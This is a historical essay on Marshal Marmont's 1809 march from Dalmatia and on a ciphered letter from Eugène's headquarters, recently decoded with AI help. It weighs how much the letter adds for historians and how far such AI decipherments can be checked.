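Golitsyn advanced slowly, and his Russian troops lost only a handful of men in combat during the whole campaign. At times they hindered their Polish allies more than they hindered the Austrians. When Poniatowski reached Kraków in July, he found that the Austrians had let a Russian detachment in first, and he had to insist on entering the city. The peace treaty still gave Russia a district of eastern Galicia with about 400,000 inhabitants.

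Eugène had no obvious source of his own on Russian movements, so he was presumably repeating what Paris told him. He may have believed the news, but its only use to Marmont was as encouragement.

### Marmont's first attempt, April and May

Marmont gathered his field army around Zara, Benkovac and Ostrovica at the end of March. By his own count, he had only 9,500 infantry and 400 cavalry, far fewer than the 16,000 men in Napoleon's January instructions, because he had to leave garrisons in seven fortified places. He also had twelve guns, so if his corps did have the 78 that others credit to it, most must have stayed behind.

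Transport was Marmont's main difficulty. He had no ambulances and no draught horses to haul food, so he requisitioned 2,000 of Dalmatia's small packhorses and raised 1,000 local troops, called Pandours, to guard them. Half the horses carried ammunition and the rest carried food and medical supplies. Once its load was used up, each horse was to carry a wounded man. Each soldier could carry food for eight days.

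Marmont also arranged a diversion. In 1791 the Ottomans had ceded a strip of land along the river Una to Austria, and the Muslim lords on the border still considered it theirs. He had the French consul stir up their anger. Shortly before the campaign they overran the strip, killed the Croats guarding it and burned the villages, then stopped at the old frontier. The Austrian commander, General Stoichevich, had to send two battalions there.

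Marmont claims that Stoichevich still outnumbered him more than two to one, with 18 battalions of 1,200 men each. That is over 21,000 infantry, but modern estimates give the Austrians only 8,000 to 9,000 men in all. History of War's *Combat of Mt Kita, 16 May 1809* describes the Austrians as "outnumbered and outclassed" and calls their orders ridiculous, since Stoichevich was supposed to contain Marmont and then invade Dalmatia. Marmont may have assumed that every Austrian battalion was at full strength and in front of him.

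The Austrians nevertheless did better at first. In the last days of April they crossed the Zrmanja, the border river, and pushed the French back. Marmont ordered a counter-attack under Major Jardet, the officer with whom he later shared a private cipher. Jardet chased the Croats into the town of Obrovac, where they captured him and 60 to 80 of his men. The Austrians later released him in an exchange.

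On 1 May Marmont drove back the Austrian outposts below Mount Kita and planned to attack the mountain the next day, but torrential rain overnight made the rivers impassable. On the evening of the 2nd a letter from Eugène brought news of Sacile by sea, and on the 3rd Marmont withdrew to Benkovac. He writes that he was lucky to have heard in time, because a victory deep in Croatia would have been useless without an army coming to meet him.

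Marmont then received a letter from Archduke John, who invited him to evacuate Dalmatia on good terms, arguing that he was completely isolated and nobody could rescue him. Marmont did not reply. Eugène had told him in March that the Austrians were surrounded, but for the moment John's account of the situation was more accurate.

### The march to Fiume

On 11 May Marmont learned of Napoleon's victory at Regensburg and of Eugène's coming advance. He set out on the 13th.

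On 16 May two of Marmont's regiments took the heights at Mount Kita. Stoichevich led about 4,000 men up the slope to win them back. Marmont sent a few troops forward with orders to retreat and draw the Austrians on, and he hid the 11th Regiment behind the crest. When the Austrians arrived out of breath, the regiment charged with the bayonet. The French captured Stoichevich, 50 officers and 800 men.

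The next day Marmont hurried ahead to Gračac with three battalions and found most of the Austrian force there. A bullet struck him in the chest, slid along his braces and bounced off, and he fainted a few minutes later. The Austrians held on until dark. Their new commander, Colonel Rebrovich, withdrew during the night after hearing that the French might outflank him (Rickard, 2010, *Combat of Gracac, 17 May 1809*). Marmont waited until the 20th for supplies and stragglers.

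The hardest fighting was at Gospić on 21 and 22 May. The town lies where four rivers meet, so Marmont tried to go around it. The Austrians crossed the Lika and struck his column while it was strung out on the march. He beat them back, but by the next morning he had 600 to 700 wounded to move, a stream divided his army, and Austrian reinforcements were said to be close. He considered abandoning his guns and wounded and escaping over the mountains, but decided to continue. The Austrians retreated that night.

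Marmont calls Gospić a complete victory. History of War's *Combat of Gospic (or Gospitsh), 21-22 May 1809* calls it a draw, and *Gospic*, an entry in Clash of Steel's database for military history enthusiasts, counts it as an Austrian victory. The percentages in the *Gospic* entry imply that only 3,000 Austrians took part, which is hard to believe because the same database's *Gracac* entry lists 8,000 in the field four days earlier. A draw seems the fairest description of the fighting, but Marmont gained the road north, which he needed more than a victory.

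Marmont nearly caught the retreating Austrians near Otočac on 25 May. History of War's *Combat of Zutalovka, 25 May 1809* describes how he led a single brigade past their rearguard to reach the main force. He blamed their escape on General Montrichard, whose division was three hours behind. The Austrians then turned off towards Karlovac, while Marmont took the road to the coast and reached Fiume (now Rijeka) on the 28th.

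| Fighting | French losses, modern estimates | Austrian losses, modern estimates | Austrian losses according to Marmont |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zrmanja, 26–30 April | 1,200 | 250 | 400 in Jardet's attack alone |
| Mount Kita, 16 May | light | 1,000 | more than 3,000 |
| Gračac, 17 May | 300 to 500 | 300 | no figure |
| Gospić, 21–22 May | about 1,000 | about 760 | more than 3,700 |

Marmont's claims about Austrian losses grew with time. A week after Gospić he told Eugène that the Austrians had lost over 2,000 men there, including the drowned. In his memoirs he claimed that more than 2,000 had drowned and that the French had taken another 1,700 prisoner. Modern estimates suggest that each side lost roughly 2,500 men over the whole campaign. These losses hurt the French more, because they had no replacements until they reached Eugène's army.

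### From Fiume to the marshal's baton

Marmont's army was in no condition for another battle when it reached Fiume. He reported on 28 May that he had six field guns with no ammunition left, about 100 cavalry horses, and packhorses that could go no farther. All three of his brigade generals had been wounded. But the road ahead was open, since Macdonald had already taken Trieste and Laibach.

Eugène promised Marmont more battalions in a letter from Ebersdorf, near Vienna. The printed date of 1 May must be a mistake, because the French were not yet near Vienna, and the troop positions in the letter fit the beginning of June. These reinforcements may explain how Marmont could join Napoleon with over 10,000 men, the number in Warlike's *Dalmatian Campaign*, when by his own count he had set out with fewer. Alternatively, he may have understated his original strength.

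Marmont marched north from Laibach into Styria, where General Gyulai was trying to supply the Austrian garrison in the citadel of Graz. A French division under General Broussier fought Gyulai there from 24 to 26 June. Gyulai got his supplies through before Marmont arrived, but the combined French forces drove him off. Napoleon then called Marmont to the Danube for the coming battle.

Marmont arrived in time for Wagram, less than eight weeks after leaving Dalmatia, but Napoleon kept his corps in reserve for most of the battle. During the pursuit, on 10 July, Marmont caught up with the Austrians at Znaim, in Moravia, and attacked what turned out to be Charles's main army, which far outnumbered his own. He held on until Masséna and Napoleon arrived the next day. The two sides agreed an armistice that night, and on 12 July Napoleon made him a marshal.

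Macdonald and Oudinot became marshals on the same day as Marmont. According to a saying in the army, France had chosen Macdonald, the army had chosen Oudinot and friendship had chosen Marmont. This was a little unfair to Marmont after his march from Dalmatia, though he had taken a great risk at Znaim and needed others to rescue him.

The peace treaty also ended Dalmatia's isolation. Austria ceded Trieste, Carniola and much of Croatia, the lands that had separated Marmont from Italy. Napoleon joined them to Dalmatia as the Illyrian Provinces and made Marmont their governor.

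### The "rabble"

Events in the Tyrol most clearly undermined Eugène's warning not to be intimidated by "a gathering of rabble". By 13 April, Tyrolean peasants had taken Innsbruck and forced several thousand Bavarian and French soldiers to surrender. Austrian regulars came to support them, and Eugène had to send part of his army to the Tyrol when he needed it against John. In August the peasants defeated Lefebvre, the first commander in the letter's list, at Bergisel outside Innsbruck. The French and Bavarians did not put down the rising until the end of the year.

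Marmont met fewer independent irregulars. Early in May he hunted down bands from the Croatian mountains that were raiding the country behind the Zrmanja. At Gospić he found that the whole population had taken up arms, partly because Austria organised the people of the border as a military community that had to turn out in wartime. Some of its men served in regular border regiments, which made up most of Stoichevich's army.

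Eugène's advice was sound if he meant armed villagers, who never stopped Marmont for long, but badly mistaken if he meant the border regiments. Marmont considered these regiments much inferior to his own troops, but they pushed him back in April and fought him to a standstill at Gračac and Gospić.

### Did Marmont receive the letter?

No published source shows that he did, though Sebeleva assumes so without giving evidence. In his memoirs, Marmont mentions the letters that reached him on 2 and 11 May but not a ciphered briefing. This is only weak evidence that he did not, because he was writing about twenty years later and his narrative also omits the letters of 8, 14 and 20 March.

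Marmont's actions do not settle the matter. He moved his troops to the border at the end of March, but Eugène had already told him to do so on the 14th and the 20th. The ciphered letter promised an order to march, and the closest match is Eugène's letter of 3 May, which told him to attack "avec la plus grande vigueur" on receiving it. Marmont may have set out before this letter arrived, since the news he received on 11 May could have come in a slightly earlier one.

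Marmont also did not act as if he believed Austria was about to collapse. When the fighting began in Italy, he decided to advance only "avec réserve et prudence", because he thought he could not leave Dalmatia safely until Eugène had won a battle. Eugène's defeat at Sacile proved this caution right. Marmont may never have seen the letter, or he may have read it and judged how much of it to believe.

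The letter also had little time to reach Marmont before the war began. Eugène's report of 18 April was probably the one that reached Marmont on 2 May, two weeks later. At that speed, a briefing that left Milan around 26 March would have arrived on about 9 April, the day before the Austrians invaded Bavaria. Messages in the other direction were no more reliable. Eugène complained on 14 and 20 March that he was still waiting for news from Dalmatia.

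## What historians learn from the letter

The Marmont letter adds little to the history of the war of 1809. Historians already had Napoleon's order of 16 March, which lists the same French and allied armies, and they have long known what those armies did next. From the letter they learn mostly about Eugène's headquarters, including how it carried out an order from Paris and how its cipher worked.

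| Subject | Known before September 2026 | What the letter adds |
|---|---|---|
| French and allied armies | Positions and strengths, from Napoleon's order | At most small differences in the figures |
| The briefing itself | Napoleon told Eugène to send one in cipher | Eugène's headquarters wrote it |
| Austrian armies | Their real positions, from Austrian records | Some of what the French told Marmont about them |
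| The warning about the "rabble" | Napoleon's version, which breaks off at "a handful" | A complete version in Eugène's letter |
| The date | 1807 in Vilcoq's article, 1809 on ARCSI's website | Late March 1809 |
| The cipher | 33 letter values and a list of words without their signs | Values for nearly all 155 signs |

The date matters least. The wrong year misled codebreakers, but Vilcoq could not read the letter, so he could not have drawn any conclusions about 1807 from it.

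The letter is useful because it shows that Eugène obeyed Napoleon's order. Historians rely heavily on Napoleon's letters, of which more than 40,000 survive, but an order shows only what he wanted. It is often harder to find out whether his subordinates did as he asked, how quickly, and with what changes. Here historians can compare the order with the letter that Eugène's staff wrote within about two weeks.

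Eugène also let the letter imply that his army was in Friuli, although he knew this was wrong. That supports the view that in March he mainly relayed Napoleon's orders, but the evidence comes from only one letter.

### The Austrians and the "rabble"

La Presse de Tunisie reports Austrian positions at Laibach, Klagenfurt, Villach and Salzburg, which may be the most interesting new details. The first three towns are in the region where Archduke John gathered the army that invaded Italy in April, so Eugène's headquarters had a fair idea of where the threat lay.

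Austrian records are a better source for the positions of John's troops, but historians need French letters from before the invasion, such as this one, to learn what the French knew. The letter's value depends partly on where its information came from. The four towns reflect the view of the war held in Paris if Napoleon supplied them, but they are the most original part of the letter if Eugène added them from his own informants.

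The warning about the "rassemblement de canailles" is a smaller gain, since it cannot prove which word is missing from Napoleon's printed order.

*Canaille* would certainly have been in character for Napoleon. His school friend Bourrienne recalled him using it in June 1792 of the crowd that had forced its way into the Tuileries palace. But Eugène had spent much of his youth around Napoleon, his stepfather, and could have picked up the insult from him. Even if somebody found the original order and it contained the word, historians would learn nothing new, because they already know that Napoleon was rude about irregular troops.

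### A key for other letters

The key may be more useful than the text. Anyone who finds another letter in this cipher can now read it by looking up each sign in the key that Church published, without an AI model or any knowledge of codebreaking. Tant's table alone would have let a historian read only about a third of the signs.

A new letter might still contain signs that Eugène's clerk never used in this one. A method developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates the share of such signs by dividing the number of signs that occur only once in the known text by its total number of signs. If the five ambiguous signs are the only ones that occur once, the share is 5 in 1,300, or about 0.4%. A second letter of the same length would therefore contain about five unfamiliar signs, few enough to guess from the words around them. It would also provide new evidence about the five ambiguous signs.

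Nobody has published a second letter in this cipher. Marmont's replies are the most likely to have used it, because a report on the strength of his garrisons would have been at least as sensitive as Eugène's briefing. Eugène's letter of 10 April, which is missing from Marmont's printed correspondence, may also have used it. There are probably few others, because Marmont no longer needed a special cipher to reach Eugène across Austrian territory once he had joined the main army that summer.

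The key is also little help with other ciphers. The table's numbers follow no order, so knowing that E can be 35 here doesn't reveal its number in another general's table. At most, a codebreaker might guess that the same office used a similar list of words.

### Is it a Rosetta Stone?

Michael Rowe, a historian of Europe at King's College London, told Live Science that the case was a bit like the Rosetta Stone, because the letter lets people test AI on a text whose contents they already know.

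Live Science makes a broader claim than Rowe, saying in its own words that historians are excited about AI becoming a modern Rosetta Stone for coded messages. Rowe's claim is easier to defend because it concerns what this one letter can show about a method.

French soldiers found the Rosetta Stone in Egypt in 1799, not far from Alexandria, where Marmont was in command. It has the same decree in Greek and in two Egyptian scripts. Scholars could read the Greek and used it to work out the Egyptian.

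Napoleon's order helps with the letter in some of the ways the Greek text on the Rosetta Stone helped with the hieroglyphs. It is readable and has much the same contents as the letter, so anyone can check whether the decipherment makes sense.

Church used his known text differently from Jean-François Champollion, who deciphered the hieroglyphs. Champollion needed the Greek text to find the values of the signs, so he had to turn to other inscriptions to prove that they were right. In Church's account, the values came from Tant's table and from patterns in ordinary French, and the order served as a check. The match is more convincing because the values did not come from the order itself.

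The order also confirms only the passages it shares with the letter, which historians already knew. For "canailles" and anything Eugène added, historians have to trust the key. They have good reason to, though it is unrelated to the Rosetta Stone.

Church's key lets historians read one letter and perhaps a few more, whereas the Rosetta Stone helped scholars read all the hieroglyphic writing that Egyptians produced over more than 3,000 years.

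A single letter is also a small sample for testing AI, and the model had help from Tant's table. A stronger test would use many enciphered letters whose plaintexts survive in archives but have not been put online. Recipients often wrote the plaintext on the letter or attached it, as someone did with Clarke's dispatch of 1812. Researchers could give a model only the cipher text and count its mistakes. Historians could then apply the resulting error rate to letters whose contents they cannot check.

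No historian of the 1809 campaign appears to have published an assessment of the letter. The more sceptical comments from specialists are about the large number of AI decipherments in general.

### Are minor letters worth reading?

Church said nobody had read the letter because historians have more important problems. On this evidence they were right to leave it alone, since reading it would have taken an expert weeks and produced a list of armies that was already in print.

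The work has now dropped to six hours of computing and a few evenings of checking. The Straits Times quotes Church as saying that "what AI mostly brings is persistence", and Linternaute quotes a post in which he says that the real difficulty was combining transcription, cataloguing, translation and codebreaking. If he is right, the change should matter most for letters that are moderately hard and not obviously important. There are a great many of these, and nobody can tell which are unimportant without reading them.

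Deciphering a letter can tell historians something new, as it did with one that Emperor Charles V sent to his ambassador in France in 1547. A team that included Cécile Pierrot, a cryptographer at the French computing institute Inria, and the historian Camille Desenclos deciphered it in 2022 after about six months of work. They learned that Charles had heard a rumour of a plot to kill him and wanted the ambassador to find out more. By contrast, historians already knew the positions of Davout and Masséna in March 1809.

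An enciphered letter from Napoleon's armies will often repeat something that survives elsewhere, because his government kept copies of its letters and editors have been printing them since the 1850s. Earlier records have more gaps. Pierrot told Agence France-Presse, as Blick reports, that thousands of enciphered documents lie in European archives, and that for entire centuries "on est complètement dans les nuées" (roughly, "we're completely in the dark"). Many of these documents are diplomatic letters, which can contain information of more lasting interest to historians than troop positions, such as an ambassador's private opinion of a king.

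In *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, the historian Breen (2026) suggests choosing problems for AI by asking whether experts have already identified the problem, whether the data are online, whether the task suits the models' particular strengths, whether writing code would help, and above all whether anyone can clearly prove or disprove a solution. He thinks groups of historians working with the newest models could make many advances, some of them important, and that this was not true a year earlier.

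The Marmont letter passes all of Breen's tests. It was on Tomokiyo's list, the photograph was on Persée, the task needed both French and code, and a wrong key would have produced nonsense. Historians still learned little from it, because a problem that is easy to check may not be important. Only Breen's first test touches on importance, and the experts who listed this problem were more interested in ciphers than in Napoleon. Historians would get better results by choosing the letters themselves, starting with those from people and years for which few other records survive.

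### More solutions than anyone can check

Researchers were applying AI to historical ciphers before September. La Nación's *La IA al rescate de la historia* (2026), a BBC Mundo report from August, describes a team of cryptologists and linguists who use AI on thousands of enciphered documents. Pierrot leads "Back in time", an Inria project in which historians, cryptographers and AI specialists are building a tool to transcribe and decipher old diplomatic and military letters.

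The general-purpose models released since then have let amateurs do similar work, and they have now solved most of Tomokiyo's list. Tomokiyo wrote on his website that 2026 would be remembered as a "turning point" for the field. According to The Straits Times, he also expects some hard problems to remain unsolved for years, because AI has less relevant material to work with on those.

His "mixed feelings" are easy to understand. Many people on his site solved ciphers for pleasure, and one fellow codebreaker told him, "I feel useless." That is a loss for them, but who breaks a cipher matters less to historians, as long as somebody who knows the subject looks at the result.

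In November, Pierrot and Desenclos asked in The Conversation whether the hundreds of texts that internet users present as deciphered are a revolution or a mirage, as Tolerance.ca's *Des centaines de textes historiques « déchiffrés » par l'IA* (2026) reports. Under the same title, the French research news service LaLIST (2026) summarizes the problem they see: plausible solutions are now so quick and easy to produce that people cannot seriously check them all.

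This worry is reasonable, and it comes from people who use AI for the same purpose. A specialist who needed one day to check each solution would take more than a working year to get through 300. Few people have the skills, and they would have to check the good solutions as well as the bad ones.

The Marmont letter is one of the easier cases to judge. A short letter with no known counterpart would be much harder, but letters without counterparts are also the ones that could teach historians the most. Amateurs could make a specialist's work easier by publishing the transcription and the complete key along with the reading, as Church did. The specialist could then go straight to the doubtful signs.

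Ciphers are a small part of what AI is changing in archives. Most unread documents are in ordinary writing, but there are too many for people to read. One French project is transcribing 10 million pages of Hebrew manuscripts. Another has transcribed 14,600 pages of medieval Latin registers from Notre-Dame in Paris. Julie Claustre, the historian who leads the Notre-Dame project, says this would have taken several decades by hand. The registers contain information about the cathedral's building work, its staff and the care of abandoned children.

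The Notre-Dame model recognizes between 88% and 94% of characters correctly, depending on the volume. That is accurate enough when historians are searching thousands of pages for a subject and can check the original. In the Marmont letter, the same error rate would mean about 80 to 160 wrong signs, and a historian could not trust Eugène's exact wording.
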